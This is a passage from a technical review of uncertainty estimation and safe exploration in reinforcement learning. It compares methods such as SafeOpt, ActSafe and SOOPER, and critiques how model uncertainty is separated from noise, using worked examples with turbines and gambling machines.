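Malekzadeh and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games with rare rewards and on a simulated motorway, averaging over ten runs. It earned more reward than three existing methods: SUNRISE, which uses model uncertainty, DLTV, which uses noise, and IV-DQN, which they classify as additive. SUNRISE did especially badly on the motorway, where the rewards penalise unsafe driving, which supports their point that an agent in a dangerous environment must take noise into account. But the methods also differ in their networks and training losses, and no experiment changes only how the uncertainties are combined, so the results can't show that adding the uncertainties caused the other methods' lower scores.

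A defender of separate estimates can accept the warning about sums but limit it to cases where both weights are positive. Clements and colleagues' agent explores according to model uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for noise, so persistent noise makes it more cautious. Separate estimates also let the designer divide by the noise, as information-directed sampling does. Malekzadeh and colleagues dismiss that approach as slow and impractical for large problems because it requires a model of the environment's dynamics, but Nikolov's version uses value estimates instead of such a model.

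Their own rule is open to a similar objection. If $\operatorname{Var}(Z)$ covers both sources of uncertainty, as they intend, then by the law of total variance it is the sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric part, and the rule subtracts both with equal weight. The fixed machine, where the return is $-10$ or 0, scores $-5 - 25 = -30$, so the agent would rather take a certain return of $-9$ on every play than try the machine once and find out how it is set. This caution may suit motorway driving, but it gives the agent no reason to explore.

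Like the exponential criterion, the rule depends on the units. If the designer counts costs in tens of euros, the fixed machine scores $-0.5 - 0.25 = -0.75$ and the certain payment scores $-0.9$, so the agent now plays the machine.

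## Safety constraints under model uncertainty

Exploration can damage a real turbine. If the designer subtracts the damage from the reward, the agent will accept any amount of damage in return for enough extra power. The designer can prevent this by leaving damage out of the reward and setting a separate limit on it.

### Limits on expected cost and on failure

A constrained MDP gives every step a safety cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total safety cost is at most $d$:

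$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

For the turbine, $c_t$ could be 1 at each step where the rotor exceeds its maximum speed and 0 otherwise. A chance constraint instead limits the probability that a run contains any failure. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, 2015) derives an upper bound on that probability for an agent that learns to classify regions as safe or unsafe while it explores.

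Limits on expected safety cost and on failure probability can rule out different policies. A policy that overspeeds for 100 steps in one run out of a thousand has an expected safety cost of 0.1, and so does a policy that overspeeds for a single step in one run out of ten, but their failure probabilities are 0.001 and 0.1. If the designer instead assigns a cost of 1 to any run with a failure, however long the failure lasts, the expected cost equals the failure probability and the two limits coincide.

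### How an average can hide a dangerous model

Both definitions assume that the agent knows the probabilities. Suppose instead that it gives belief 0.9 to a model in which a policy fails in 1 per cent of runs, and belief 0.1 to a model in which it fails in 30 per cent. The average failure probability is $0.9 \cdot 0.01 + 0.1 \cdot 0.3 = 0.039$, which is below a limit of 0.05 even though the failure rate under the second model is six times that limit.

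For a single run, 0.039 is the right failure probability for the agent to use. But 1,000 runs all share the same unknown failure rate, so the operator will see either about 10 failures or about 300, not the average of 39.

The alternative is to require the limit to hold under every plausible model. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models that the data have not ruled out, the policy must satisfy

$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t \,\Big|\, m\Big] \le d$$

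If $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true model, the true expected cost is at most $d$. The policy in the example fails this test at 95 per cent confidence, because a set holding 95 per cent of the belief must include both models. At 90 per cent confidence, a set containing only the first model is enough, so the policy passes.

A guarantee of this kind therefore contains two probabilities. The failure limit bounds the probability of failure due to noise within each plausible model. The confidence level is the probability that the true model is in the plausible set, and the guarantee does not apply if it isn't. With a failure limit of 0.05 and a confidence level of 95 per cent, the overall probability of failure could be as high as $0.05 + 0.95 \cdot 0.05 = 0.0975$.

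### Certifying new settings from safe ones

A worst-case limit can stop learning altogether. If the agent may play the fixed machine only when its expected cost is at most 5 under both settings, it will never play and so never learn the setting. An agent can explore safely only if it can learn something about other actions by taking actions it already knows to be safe.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm, SafeOpt, on this idea. It searches for the best of a finite set of settings by trying them one at a time, and the expected result of every trial must stay above a threshold $h$. The designer supplies at least one safe starting setting and a number $L$, the most that the result can change per unit of distance between settings. A Gaussian process gives a confidence interval for each setting. If $\ell(x)$ is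 the lower end of the interval at a safe setting $x$, SafeOpt certifies every setting $x'$ for which

$$\ell(x) - L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \ge h$$

For example, suppose the threshold is 10 and the output changes by at most 2 per degree of blade angle. If the lower bound at 5 degrees is 16, every angle from 2 to 8 degrees is safe. If a trial at 8 degrees then raises the lower bound there to 14, the safe range extends to 10 degrees. At each step, SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest interval among the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the range.

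The guarantee requires that $L$ be correct and that the function's norm, which measures its smoothness, be at most a known bound $B$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every trial is safe, and after a finite number of trials SafeOpt finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. If a band of unsafe angles separates the true optimum from the starting point, SafeOpt never crosses it.

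The theorem requires very wide intervals. Their half-width at trial $t$ is the posterior standard deviation times the square root of $2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ trials could provide about the function. At the tenth trial, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t = 1$, the half-width is at least 211 posterior standard deviations. Sui and colleagues warn that overly conservative intervals slow the search considerably.

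In simulations, SafeOpt found better settings on average than a method that always tried the most promising safe setting. That method sometimes got stuck because it ignored poor settings at the edge of the safe range, even though testing them would have extended the range. The test functions came from the same Gaussian process that SafeOpt used, so its assumptions held. Another test used records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad settings are often painful. An ordinary optimiser soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable set.

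*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* does not require the designer to choose a number like $L$. It uses the Gaussian process directly to find the most informative settings among those that are probably safe.

### States from which the system can recover

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, but an action on a physical system changes its state. The new state can be harmless in itself and still be one from which the system cannot recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines safety by a policy's region of attraction. A system that starts inside this region never leaves it and eventually settles at the target state.

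The method finds a region of attraction using a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate. If the policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state where $v \le c$, those states form a region of attraction. With a learned model, the next value of $v$ is uncertain, so the method requires the upper confidence bound on that value to be lower than the current value. It checks this condition on a grid of states and adds a margin for the gaps between them.

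Suppose $v$ is a cart's distance from its target. At a distance of 10, the model predicts that the next distance will be 8, give or take 1, so the upper bound is 9 and the state passes. At 20, it predicts 18.5, give or take 2, so the upper bound is 20.5, which is more than 20, and the state fails. If further data from within the safe region narrow the error to 1, the bound falls to 19.5 and the state at 20 passes too.

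The algorithm alternates between collecting informative data inside the region and adjusting the policy to enlarge it. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated region always lies within the true one. They assume deterministic dynamics that change smoothly with state and action, a calibrated model (one whose confidence intervals contain the true values at the stated rate), a suitable Lyapunov function, and an initial policy that works near the target. In simulation, the algorithm improved a neural network that balances a pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

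The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per measurement, two measurements need 10,000 grid points, and ten need $10^{20}$. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method also relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step.

### One uncertainty, two opposite uses

An exploring agent has a reason to visit states where its model is uncertain, because it will learn something there, and a reason to avoid them, because they may be dangerous. If its objective adds a bonus for uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for the same uncertainty, the two terms combine into a single weight. Later methods avoid this by treating uncertainty pessimistically in the safety constraint and rewarding it in the objective.

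Suppose the limit on expected safety cost is 5, and the agent can choose among three policies whose costs it knows only approximately. The cost is $2 \pm 0.5$ for policy A, $3 \pm 1.5$ for B and $4 \pm 3$ for C. The agent would learn most from running C, but the cost could be as high as 7. A and B are safe under every plausible model, so the agent runs B, which is more informative than A. If B and C depend on the same unknown, the data from B may narrow the estimate for C to $4 \pm 0.8$, and the agent can then run C within the limit.

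ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, introduced, applies this rule to policies for continuous states and actions. If $\sigma_n(s,a)$ is the model's epistemic standard deviation in episode $n$ and $\mathcal{M}_n$ the set of plausible models, the practical form of its exploration phase solves

$$\max_\pi\, \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}_n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert \sigma_n(s_t,a_t) \rVert \,\Big|\, m\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{m' \in \mathcal{M}_n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t \,\Big|\, m'\Big] \le d$$

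ActSafe evaluates its objective under the plausible model in which the policy would encounter the most uncertainty, and its constraint under the plausible model in which the policy would do the most damage. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops seeking uncertainty and maximises the reward under the same constraint.

A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, every episode satisfies the limit and the final policy is nearly the best that safe expansion can reach. They assume a starting set of safe policies, normally distributed noise, smooth costs and dynamics, and dynamics that a Gaussian process can represent with a bounded norm. But their bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

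With Gaussian process models, ActSafe learned to control a pendulum and a pole on a cart without violating the safety limits over ten episodes. A version that planned with the average model violated them, as did an exploration method that ignored safety. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. This version violated the limits much less often than competing methods on a standard set of robot tasks, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps of data collection without penalties for unsafe behaviour. They compare this warm-up, which made up less than 5 per cent of all the data, to practice under supervision. It replaces the theorem's safe starting policies, so the results support the method only where such practice is possible. Even after the warm-up, the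 agent broke the limit once in one of the extra tasks with rare rewards.

### Falling back on a safe policy

Operators often already have a controller that is safe but inefficient. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, lets the learning agent act until it might use up the safety budget, and then hands control to the old policy. Before each action $a_t$ it checks whether

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

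The sum is the safety cost so far, and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the old policy. Suppose the limit is 10 and there is no discounting. After a cost of 6, an action with $Q = 3$ is allowed. After a cost of 7, an action with $Q = 3.5$ would risk a total of 10.5, so the old policy takes over.

The agent plans its own policy in roll-outs from a learned model. Each roll-out ends where the old policy would take over in reality, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the old policy would collect from there. It learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely collect more reward by itself. A bonus for model uncertainty makes it explore while it works on the task, whereas ActSafe's first episodes are for exploration alone. Wendl and colleagues use this to bound the total reward lost over all episodes, and they show that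 the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The safety theorem needs assumptions like those of ActSafe, with the old policy as the safe starting point. Finding the worst plausible model is too hard, so SOOPER adds a multiple of the model uncertainty to the safety cost at every step. The multiple in the theorem is very large. It is 5,940 with four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, safety costs of at most 1, intervals of two standard deviations and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With that multiple, a model uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add nearly 600 to the estimated total cost, although the true total cannot exceed 100. The multiple shrinks as the noise grows, because noise makes two models' forecasts harder to tell apart.

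In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the old policy on dynamics that differed from those it would later face. SOOPER kept the safety cost within the limit in all five, and no competitor that also did so performed better. The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the reward rose to roughly twice the old policy's, and the measured safety cost stayed within the limit throughout.

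### Checking every sampled model

Drawing several models from the posterior and enforcing the limit on each also avoids the search for the worst model. The less likely the dangerous models are, the more draws it takes to include one. In the example with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, five independent draws miss the dangerous model with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and it takes 29 draws to bring that probability below 0.05.

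In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw whole dynamics functions from a Gaussian process before collecting any data. After each episode, they clip every function to the current confidence intervals. Under every sampled function, a policy must then keep its expected safety cost below the limit $d$ minus a margin. If at least one function is close to the true dynamics, the margin covers the remaining difference, and the policy is also safe on the real system.

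The number of samples the theorem requires for this to be likely rises exponentially with the number of state variables. Under one plausible choice of constants ($B = 2$ and a small-ball exponent of 3), 95 per cent confidence requires about 66,000 samples with two state variables and 1.5 billion with four. The small-ball exponent reflects how rarely a random function stays close to a given one. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

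They also replace the exploration bonus with a second constraint. The policy maximises the reward, but it must pass through a minimum amount of model uncertainty in each episode. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, the agent has little left to learn within the safe set, and training stops. On a simulated pendulum, this approach reached a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration.

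With Gaussian processes, the method stayed within the limit in every episode on the pendulum and the cart-pole. Enforcing the limit only on the average model led to violations in both tasks. In three training runs on the race car, the method also stayed safe and improved on its starting policy, while a version that used the average of its cost estimates incurred more cost from collisions. The theorem for Gaussian processes doesn't cover the race car, because its model was an ensemble of neural networks. Ensemble members can also share an error, so every sampled model can satisfy the limit while the real car violates it.

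### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

Some agents have no safe starting policy and must learn from failures, but they can make those failures less harmful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a mobile robot to predict the probability of a collision from sensor readings, and to estimate the uncertainty in that prediction. The planner's objective depends on both, so the robot moves slowly in unfamiliar surroundings and speeds up as its predictions become more certain. Halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter, and the robot still learns where the obstacle is.

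An agent can also ask an expert for advice. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car learns to cross junctions without traffic lights. It asks for advice when its estimate of either model uncertainty or noise is high compared with recent values. Several networks predict the distribution of returns. Their disagreement about the worst outcomes measures model uncertainty, and the spread of the worst outcomes for the chosen action measures noise. The expert is the simulator's rule-based driver, which knows the position of every vehicle and is available only during training.

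The table gives the percentage of successful crossings after training, with standard deviations over repeated training and test runs. The budget is the share of training during which the car may receive advice.

| Training | Dense traffic | Maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67.0 ± 5.4 | 55.3 ± 6.5 |
| Advice for one step at a time, 50% budget | 67.3 ± 4.3 | 52.7 ± 5.6 |
| Advice for five steps at a time, 25% budget | 69.4 ± 5.3 | 57.7 ± 8.6 |
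| Advice for five steps at a time, 50% budget | 73.5 ± 4.8 | 60.7 ± 2.7 |
| Advice for five steps at a time, 75% budget | 64.2 ± 3.8 | 47.1 ± 3.8 |

Advice helped when the car followed it long enough to cover a whole manoeuvre, but too much advice made the car perform worse than it did with none. The best gain is only about one standard deviation, and it comes from the best of several settings that the researchers compared on the same test junctions. They did not test requests based on model uncertainty alone or noise alone, so it is unclear whether the car needed both.

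After training, Abouelazm and colleagues added a rule that brakes the car to a stop whenever its noise estimate is unusually high. This raised the success rate in dense traffic from 73.5 to 76 per cent. Stopping makes sense before a junction where the car cannot see all the traffic, but a sudden stop on a motorway could cause a collision.

### What noise does to a limit when the model is known

More data can narrow the set of plausible models to one, but it cannot remove the noise that produces bad runs. Ten plays of the coin machine cost 50 on average, which satisfies an expected-cost limit of 50, but the total exceeds 50 in 38 per cent of runs. A designer who wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit has to raise it to 80 or allow fewer plays.

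The margin below a turbine's maximum rotor speed has to allow for both gusts and model error. Suppose the maximum is 20 revolutions per minute, and gusts shift the speed independently at each step by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. To keep the probability of any overspeed in 100 steps at 5 per cent, the controller must keep the probability at each step near 0.05 per cent. That takes a margin of 3.28 standard deviations, or 1.64 revolutions per minute. If the model's prediction of the speed may also be wrong by up to 0.6, the controller has to aim for 17.76 instead of 18.36. Better data can remove the need for the extra 0.6, but the controller will still need the 1.64 to allow for gusts.

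ActSafe and its two successors allow for noise in the dynamics, but they limit only the expected total cost, so a single run can exceed $d$ even when every assumption holds. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) consider this too weak for systems that one violation can damage. Their example is a Mars rover that has to learn which squares of a map are safe. Like SafeOpt, their algorithm certifies squares close to those already known to be safe. It also requires a safe route into each new square and a safe route back.

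The rover estimates a square's safety by averaging the measurements taken within a fixed radius of it, which takes far less computation than a Gaussian process. Part of the error bound comes from measurement noise and shrinks as data accumulate. The rest equals the radius times the maximum rate at which safety can change with distance, so more data doesn't reduce it. On artificial maps and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe squares as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without violating the safety constraint.

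Murali and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the rover stays safe at every step. To obtain this guarantee, they assume that the rover knows exactly where each move will take it, so noise affects only its measurements. If the wheels can slip, a rover that aims for a safe square may end up on an unsafe one, even if it has measured both accurately.

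## Whether the measures separate what they claim to separate

The risk penalties, exploration bonuses and safety limits described so far rely on estimates of model uncertainty. Researchers have challenged four assumptions behind those estimates: that they measure something other than noise, that more data reduces model uncertainty, that disagreement within an ensemble approximates a posterior, and that one way of separating model uncertainty from noise suits every use. Most of their experiments are on image or text classification, so the results apply only partly to control.

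### Ignorance, conflict and correlated estimates

Suppose an agent knows nothing about the probability that a machine charges 10, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The entropy split gives only 0.28 bits of model uncertainty for the next play and 0.72 bits of noise. For the fixed machine, it gives 1 bit of model uncertainty, the highest possible value, even though the agent has already narrowed the probability to 0 or 1. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* concludes that mutual information measures conflict between models, not ignorance. One property the paper lists for a good measure is that it should be highest for a uniform belief.

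The measure should also stay the same when a belief shifts without changing its spread. Mutual information fails this test too. It rises from 0.039 to 0.068 bits when a belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 shifts to between 0.6 and 1.

The paper's third criticism, that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean, is mistaken. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the individual models. Such a spread leaves the first term unchanged and lowers the second, because entropy is concave, so mutual information rises. The paper's own example compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5.

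A defender of mutual information can accept the first two results, because 1 bit and 0.28 bits correctly measure what the agent will learn from the next play. One play reveals the fixed machine's setting but gives little information about an unknown probability. However, the two values are poor measures of how much the agent has left to learn. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) states that splitting the variance of each category avoids the failures. That split ignores shifts, but like mutual information it ranks the fixed machine higher, with an epistemic variance of 25 compared with 8.3 for the uniform belief.

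The noise estimate has a different weakness, because it depends on what the agent knows. With the uniform belief, the agent puts the noise variance at 16.7 before the first play of any machine. If the machine always charges 10, the true noise is zero, but the estimate is still 7.1 after ten plays and 1.0 after a hundred. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reports the same pattern in image classifiers. In three of four combinations of method and dataset, the estimated noise started high and fell as the training set grew, although the images were no less noisy. The split between model uncertainty and noise also depended on the method. When classifiers trained on rectangles were tested on irregular polygons, an approximate Bayesian network attributed almost all the extra uncertainty to the model, while an ensemble's estimates of model uncertainty and noise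 both rose.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, review further evidence from image classification, including a 2024 benchmark that Kirchhof wrote with Bálint Mucsányi and Seong Joon Oh. Across methods including ensembles, Gaussian processes and evidential networks, the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since unusual images may also be ambiguous. But the aleatoric estimates also detected unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic estimates did, and the epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as the aleatoric estimates did.

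*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the link between the two estimates is arithmetic. Suppose a posterior gives 2 per cent of its weight to models that are certain of class B, and the rest to models that are certain of class A. The total uncertainty is 0.098 nats, all of it model uncertainty. An ensemble of five cannot represent this belief, because each member has 20 per cent of the weight. The ensemble matches the 2 per cent probability of B with the least noise when four members are certain of A and the fifth gives B a probability of 10 per cent. The decomposition then gives 0.065 nats of noise and only 0.033 of model uncertainty.

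Christensen and colleagues prove for two classes that no other set of five forecasts with the same total has less noise, and they conjecture a similar limit for more classes. The constraint applies only where the estimated noise is at most $\log(2)/N$ nats for $N$ members, or 0.14 nats for five, so a larger ensemble weakens it. It does not apply to a dynamics model that predicts a continuous state by a mean and a variance, because the members' means can differ by any amount at any level of noise.

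### Model uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

Young's case against equating "epistemic" with "reducible" amounts to placing the two gambling machines side by side. The agent wants to predict the fixed machine, but all its data come from the coin machine. If $J$ is the fixed machine's setting, $D_n$ the record of $n$ coin plays and $Y$ the next cost on the fixed machine, then $D_n$ is independent of both $J$ and $Y$, and so

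$$I(J; Y \mid D_n) = I(J; Y) = \log 2 \quad \text{for every } n$$

A million coin plays leave the model uncertainty at 1 bit, while one play of the fixed machine removes it.

Young's theorem follows directly. Mutual information, the usual measure, counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic. Under the usual definition, uncertainty is epistemic only if more training data would remove it, so this uncertainty would be aleatoric, even though the fixed machine has no noise. No classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

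The natural reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some kind of data. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but points out that whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on what data the agent can collect. In practice, many systems take "reducible" to mean reducible by more data from the same source. For example, an active-learning program may respond to high epistemic uncertainty by drawing more examples from the source it already uses.

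More data can increase the epistemic estimate. Suppose a machine's setting and its next cost are independent fair bits, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, knowing the setting would not help to predict the cost, so the mutual information between them is zero. After the report, the setting determines the cost, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The forecast of the cost is still even odds, but all of its uncertainty is now classified as model uncertainty.

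A small share of useful observations helps, but halving that share doubles the total number of observations needed. In Young's noisy version, the second machine departs from its setting 10 per cent of the time. If one observation in a thousand comes from that machine, at least a quarter of the model uncertainty remains on average after 780 observations.

Young does not study control, but one can infer a limit on what a policy can learn if it stays in a safe region. Suppose a turbine controller keeps the rotor below 15 revolutions per minute, and the tower may or may not resonate at speeds above 18. If the resonance has no detectable effect at lower speeds, the controller can run for years without learning whether it exists. Its model uncertainty at the speeds it visits may fall almost to zero, but that is not evidence about what happens at the higher speeds.

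SafeOpt and ActSafe can expand their safe regions because they assume that the system changes smoothly, so data near the boundary give information about what lies just beyond it. In Young's construction, data near the boundary give no such information. If the smoothness assumption is wrong, the certified region may include dangerous states. Without the assumption, the region cannot grow, and an operator needs another source of data, such as a supervised test at higher speed or records from a similar turbine.

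### Ensembles that agree when they should not

Suppose developers train several networks to predict the first cost on a new machine, using records of many fixed machines, half set to "always 10" and half to "always 0". The best single forecast is a 50 per cent chance of 10. Every well-trained network learns this forecast, so the networks agree and the split classifies all the uncertainty as noise. This is the correct result for the coin machine but wrong for a fixed machine, where the only uncertainty is which setting it has.

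Young proves that disagreement vanishes in this way whenever training brings every ensemble member to the same best forecast. In a test with eight small networks, the true model uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout. The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000.

This result applies to networks that learn one prediction rule from many related problems. Dynamics ensembles usually learn from a single dataset that many different functions fit equally well, so their members can still disagree. Young analyses a linear version of this case, with more weights than data points. Training changes the weights only in the directions that the data constrain, and each member keeps its random starting values in the others. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$ and the Bayesian prior has standard deviation $\tau$, then at every input

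$$\text{ensemble variance} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right)^2 \cdot \text{posterior variance}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, the ensemble's variance is a quarter of the correct variance at every input, so it still ranks the inputs correctly. The data cannot determine the right value of $\alpha$ for the directions they leave unconstrained. The designer has to choose it, just as a Bayesian has to choose a prior. Osband's random prior functions make that choice explicit.

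Real networks differ from this linear case in several ways, and one is that every member may have the wrong form. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ without noise, the inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and every member fits a straight line. With unlimited data, all the members converge to the flat line $y = 1/3$. Their disagreement is then zero, and their estimated noise variance is 0.089, all of which is error from fitting a line to a curve. At $x = 2$ they still predict 1/3, although the truth is 4.

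Kirchhof and colleagues describe a dispute over what to call this error. Some researchers count it as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it within the chosen class of models. Others disagree because a better class of models would remove it. The label matters for policy search because a penalty on epistemic risk alone misses the error, while a penalty on noise may capture it. As with the reward-model ensembles described earlier, a mistake that all members share does not show up as disagreement between them.

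The predictions of larger networks can also differ less even when data remain limited, an effect called epistemic collapse. Christensen and colleagues cite Andreas Kirsch's 2025 proposal that this happens because a large network itself acts as an ensemble. If each network averages ten independent predictors, the variance between networks is a tenth of the variance between the predictors. Kirsch supported the idea with experiments on wider networks and on ensembles of ensembles.

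In Christensen and colleagues' own tests on small photographs and handwritten digits, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20 per cent as they increased the networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters. Some of the decline in uncertainty may be justified, since the larger networks were also more accurate. Adding members to an ensemble raised the epistemic share, partly because estimating entropy from few members introduces a bias. After they corrected for this bias, the average epistemic estimate stayed mostly flat as members were added.

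Tests without noise can hide all these problems. If the true noise is zero, all the uncertainty is model uncertainty, and a measure that confuses the two can score as well as one that separates them. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty estimators for language models perform well on unambiguous questions but close to chance on ambiguous ones. Tests on the deterministic robot simulators common in offline reinforcement learning have the same limitation.

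*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes two opposite errors in language models' uncertainty scores. When a question has several valid answers, the scores rise even for correct answers. When the question is ambiguous, the model often settles on one interpretation and answers consistently, so its scores stay below those for wrong answers. The second error could also occur in control, where a dynamics model that predicts only one of two likely outcomes would look confident.

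### Different splits for different purposes

According to Kirchhof and colleagues, researchers don't agree on whether a belief like the one about the fixed machine has high or low epistemic uncertainty. Those who measure how much the plausible models disagree would put it at its maximum, because the two remaining models contradict each other. Those who count the plausible models would put it close to zero, because only two remain. Those who measure distance from the training data would say it depends on where the data lie.

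They focus mainly on chatbots. The uncertainty from an ambiguous request is reducible if the chatbot can ask what the user meant, but not if it must answer at once. They recommend starting from the task and choosing whichever estimator helps, even if it isn't purely epistemic or aleatoric. They accept that the distinction is still useful during training, particularly for choosing which data to collect.

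*Subjective Risk Decomposition* traces the conflicting measures to both the loss function and how the designer will use the models. Suppose one model is certain the cost will be 10 and another is certain it will be 0. If the operator will pick one at random and rely on it, their disagreement is uncertainty about the model. If the operator will average them into a single forecaster, the disagreement becomes part of that forecaster's entropy, which researchers usually label aleatoric.

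The paper's decomposition also has a third term, which measures how far the averaged forecast is from the truth. With squared error, it is the squared difference between the forecast mean and the true mean. If the fixed machine always charges 10, an agent that is evenly divided between the settings has an epistemic variance of 25 and a third term of 25. If every model in an ensemble instead assigns probability 1 to "always 0", the epistemic variance is zero and the third term is 100. A program cannot compute this term without observations from the real machine.

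*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) trains the epistemic and noise estimates separately to try to keep them apart. It attaches several small predictors to one language model and uses the variance between them as the epistemic estimate. For the noise estimate, a separate output learns to predict how uncertain human annotators were about each text. On restaurant reviews, with the smallest language model tested, the noise estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' uncertainty, against 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. The correlation between the epistemic estimate and the model's errors was much lower, at 0.25, against 0.20 for the ensemble.

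The improvement in the noise estimate is unsurprising, since the network learned from labels of the same kind. But it shows that direct evidence about noise can help separate the two estimates. In control problems, a simulator can supply such evidence by repeating the same action from the same state many times. The operator of a real turbine cannot repeat the same gust, and has to infer the noise from similar situations.

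### Testing the estimates on a policy's own path

Most of the control experiments in earlier sections measured rewards, costs or safety violations. They show that an epistemic estimate can be useful, but not that it is accurate. Depeweg and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy by showing that their penalty on epistemic risk reduced the gap between predicted and real cost. But a smaller gap for a whole policy does not show whether the estimate was highest at the steps where the model was most wrong, or whether it was the right size.

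A direct test would run the finished policy in a simulator and compare the model's mean forecast with the true mean outcome at each state the policy visits. One outcome per state is not enough, because its squared distance from the forecast includes noise, as in prioritised replay, so an estimate that tracked only noise could appear to predict errors. Repeating each action from the same state and averaging the outcomes isolates the squared error of the forecast mean. The rank correlation between that error and the epistemic variance shows whether the estimate identifies the worst predictions. The ratio of their averages, which should be close to 1, shows whether the estimate is the right size.

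How accurate the estimate has to be depends on what the designer does with it:

| Use | What the epistemic estimate must get right |
|---|---|
| Choosing the most informative measurement | The ranking of the candidates |
| Stopping roll-outs above a threshold tuned on the real system | The ranking of the states |
| A penalty or bonus whose weight the designer tunes on the real system | The sizes, up to a common factor |
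| A penalty or bonus whose weight the designer fixes in advance | The actual sizes |
| CVaR over the belief about models | The actual distribution, especially its bad end |
| Safety limits that must hold for every plausible model | Intervals that contain the truth at the stated rate |

Posterior sampling does not fit neatly into the table, because it only needs the sampled models to agree eventually on the best action.

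Even the ranking may be wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from how strongly a prediction responds to small changes in a network's weights, and leave the overall scale undetermined. On small artificial problems, the rank correlation between their estimates and those from a slow simulation of the posterior ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. When they used the combined epistemic and noise estimate to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, it scored 0.63 on questions that invite plausible but false answers, and close to the chance level of 0.5 on factual recall.

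A penalty needs more than a correct ranking of uncertainties because it is added to the predicted cost. Suppose three policies have predicted costs of 50, 46 and 43 and epistemic standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. With a weight of 2, their scores are 52, 50 and 49, so the third policy is chosen for its low score. If the third standard deviation should be 9, the uncertainties keep the same ranking, but the third score becomes 61 and the second policy is chosen. If every estimate is instead half its correct size, doubling the weight corrects the penalties exactly. Young's linear ensemble has this simpler kind of error, in which all the estimates are wrong by the same factor.

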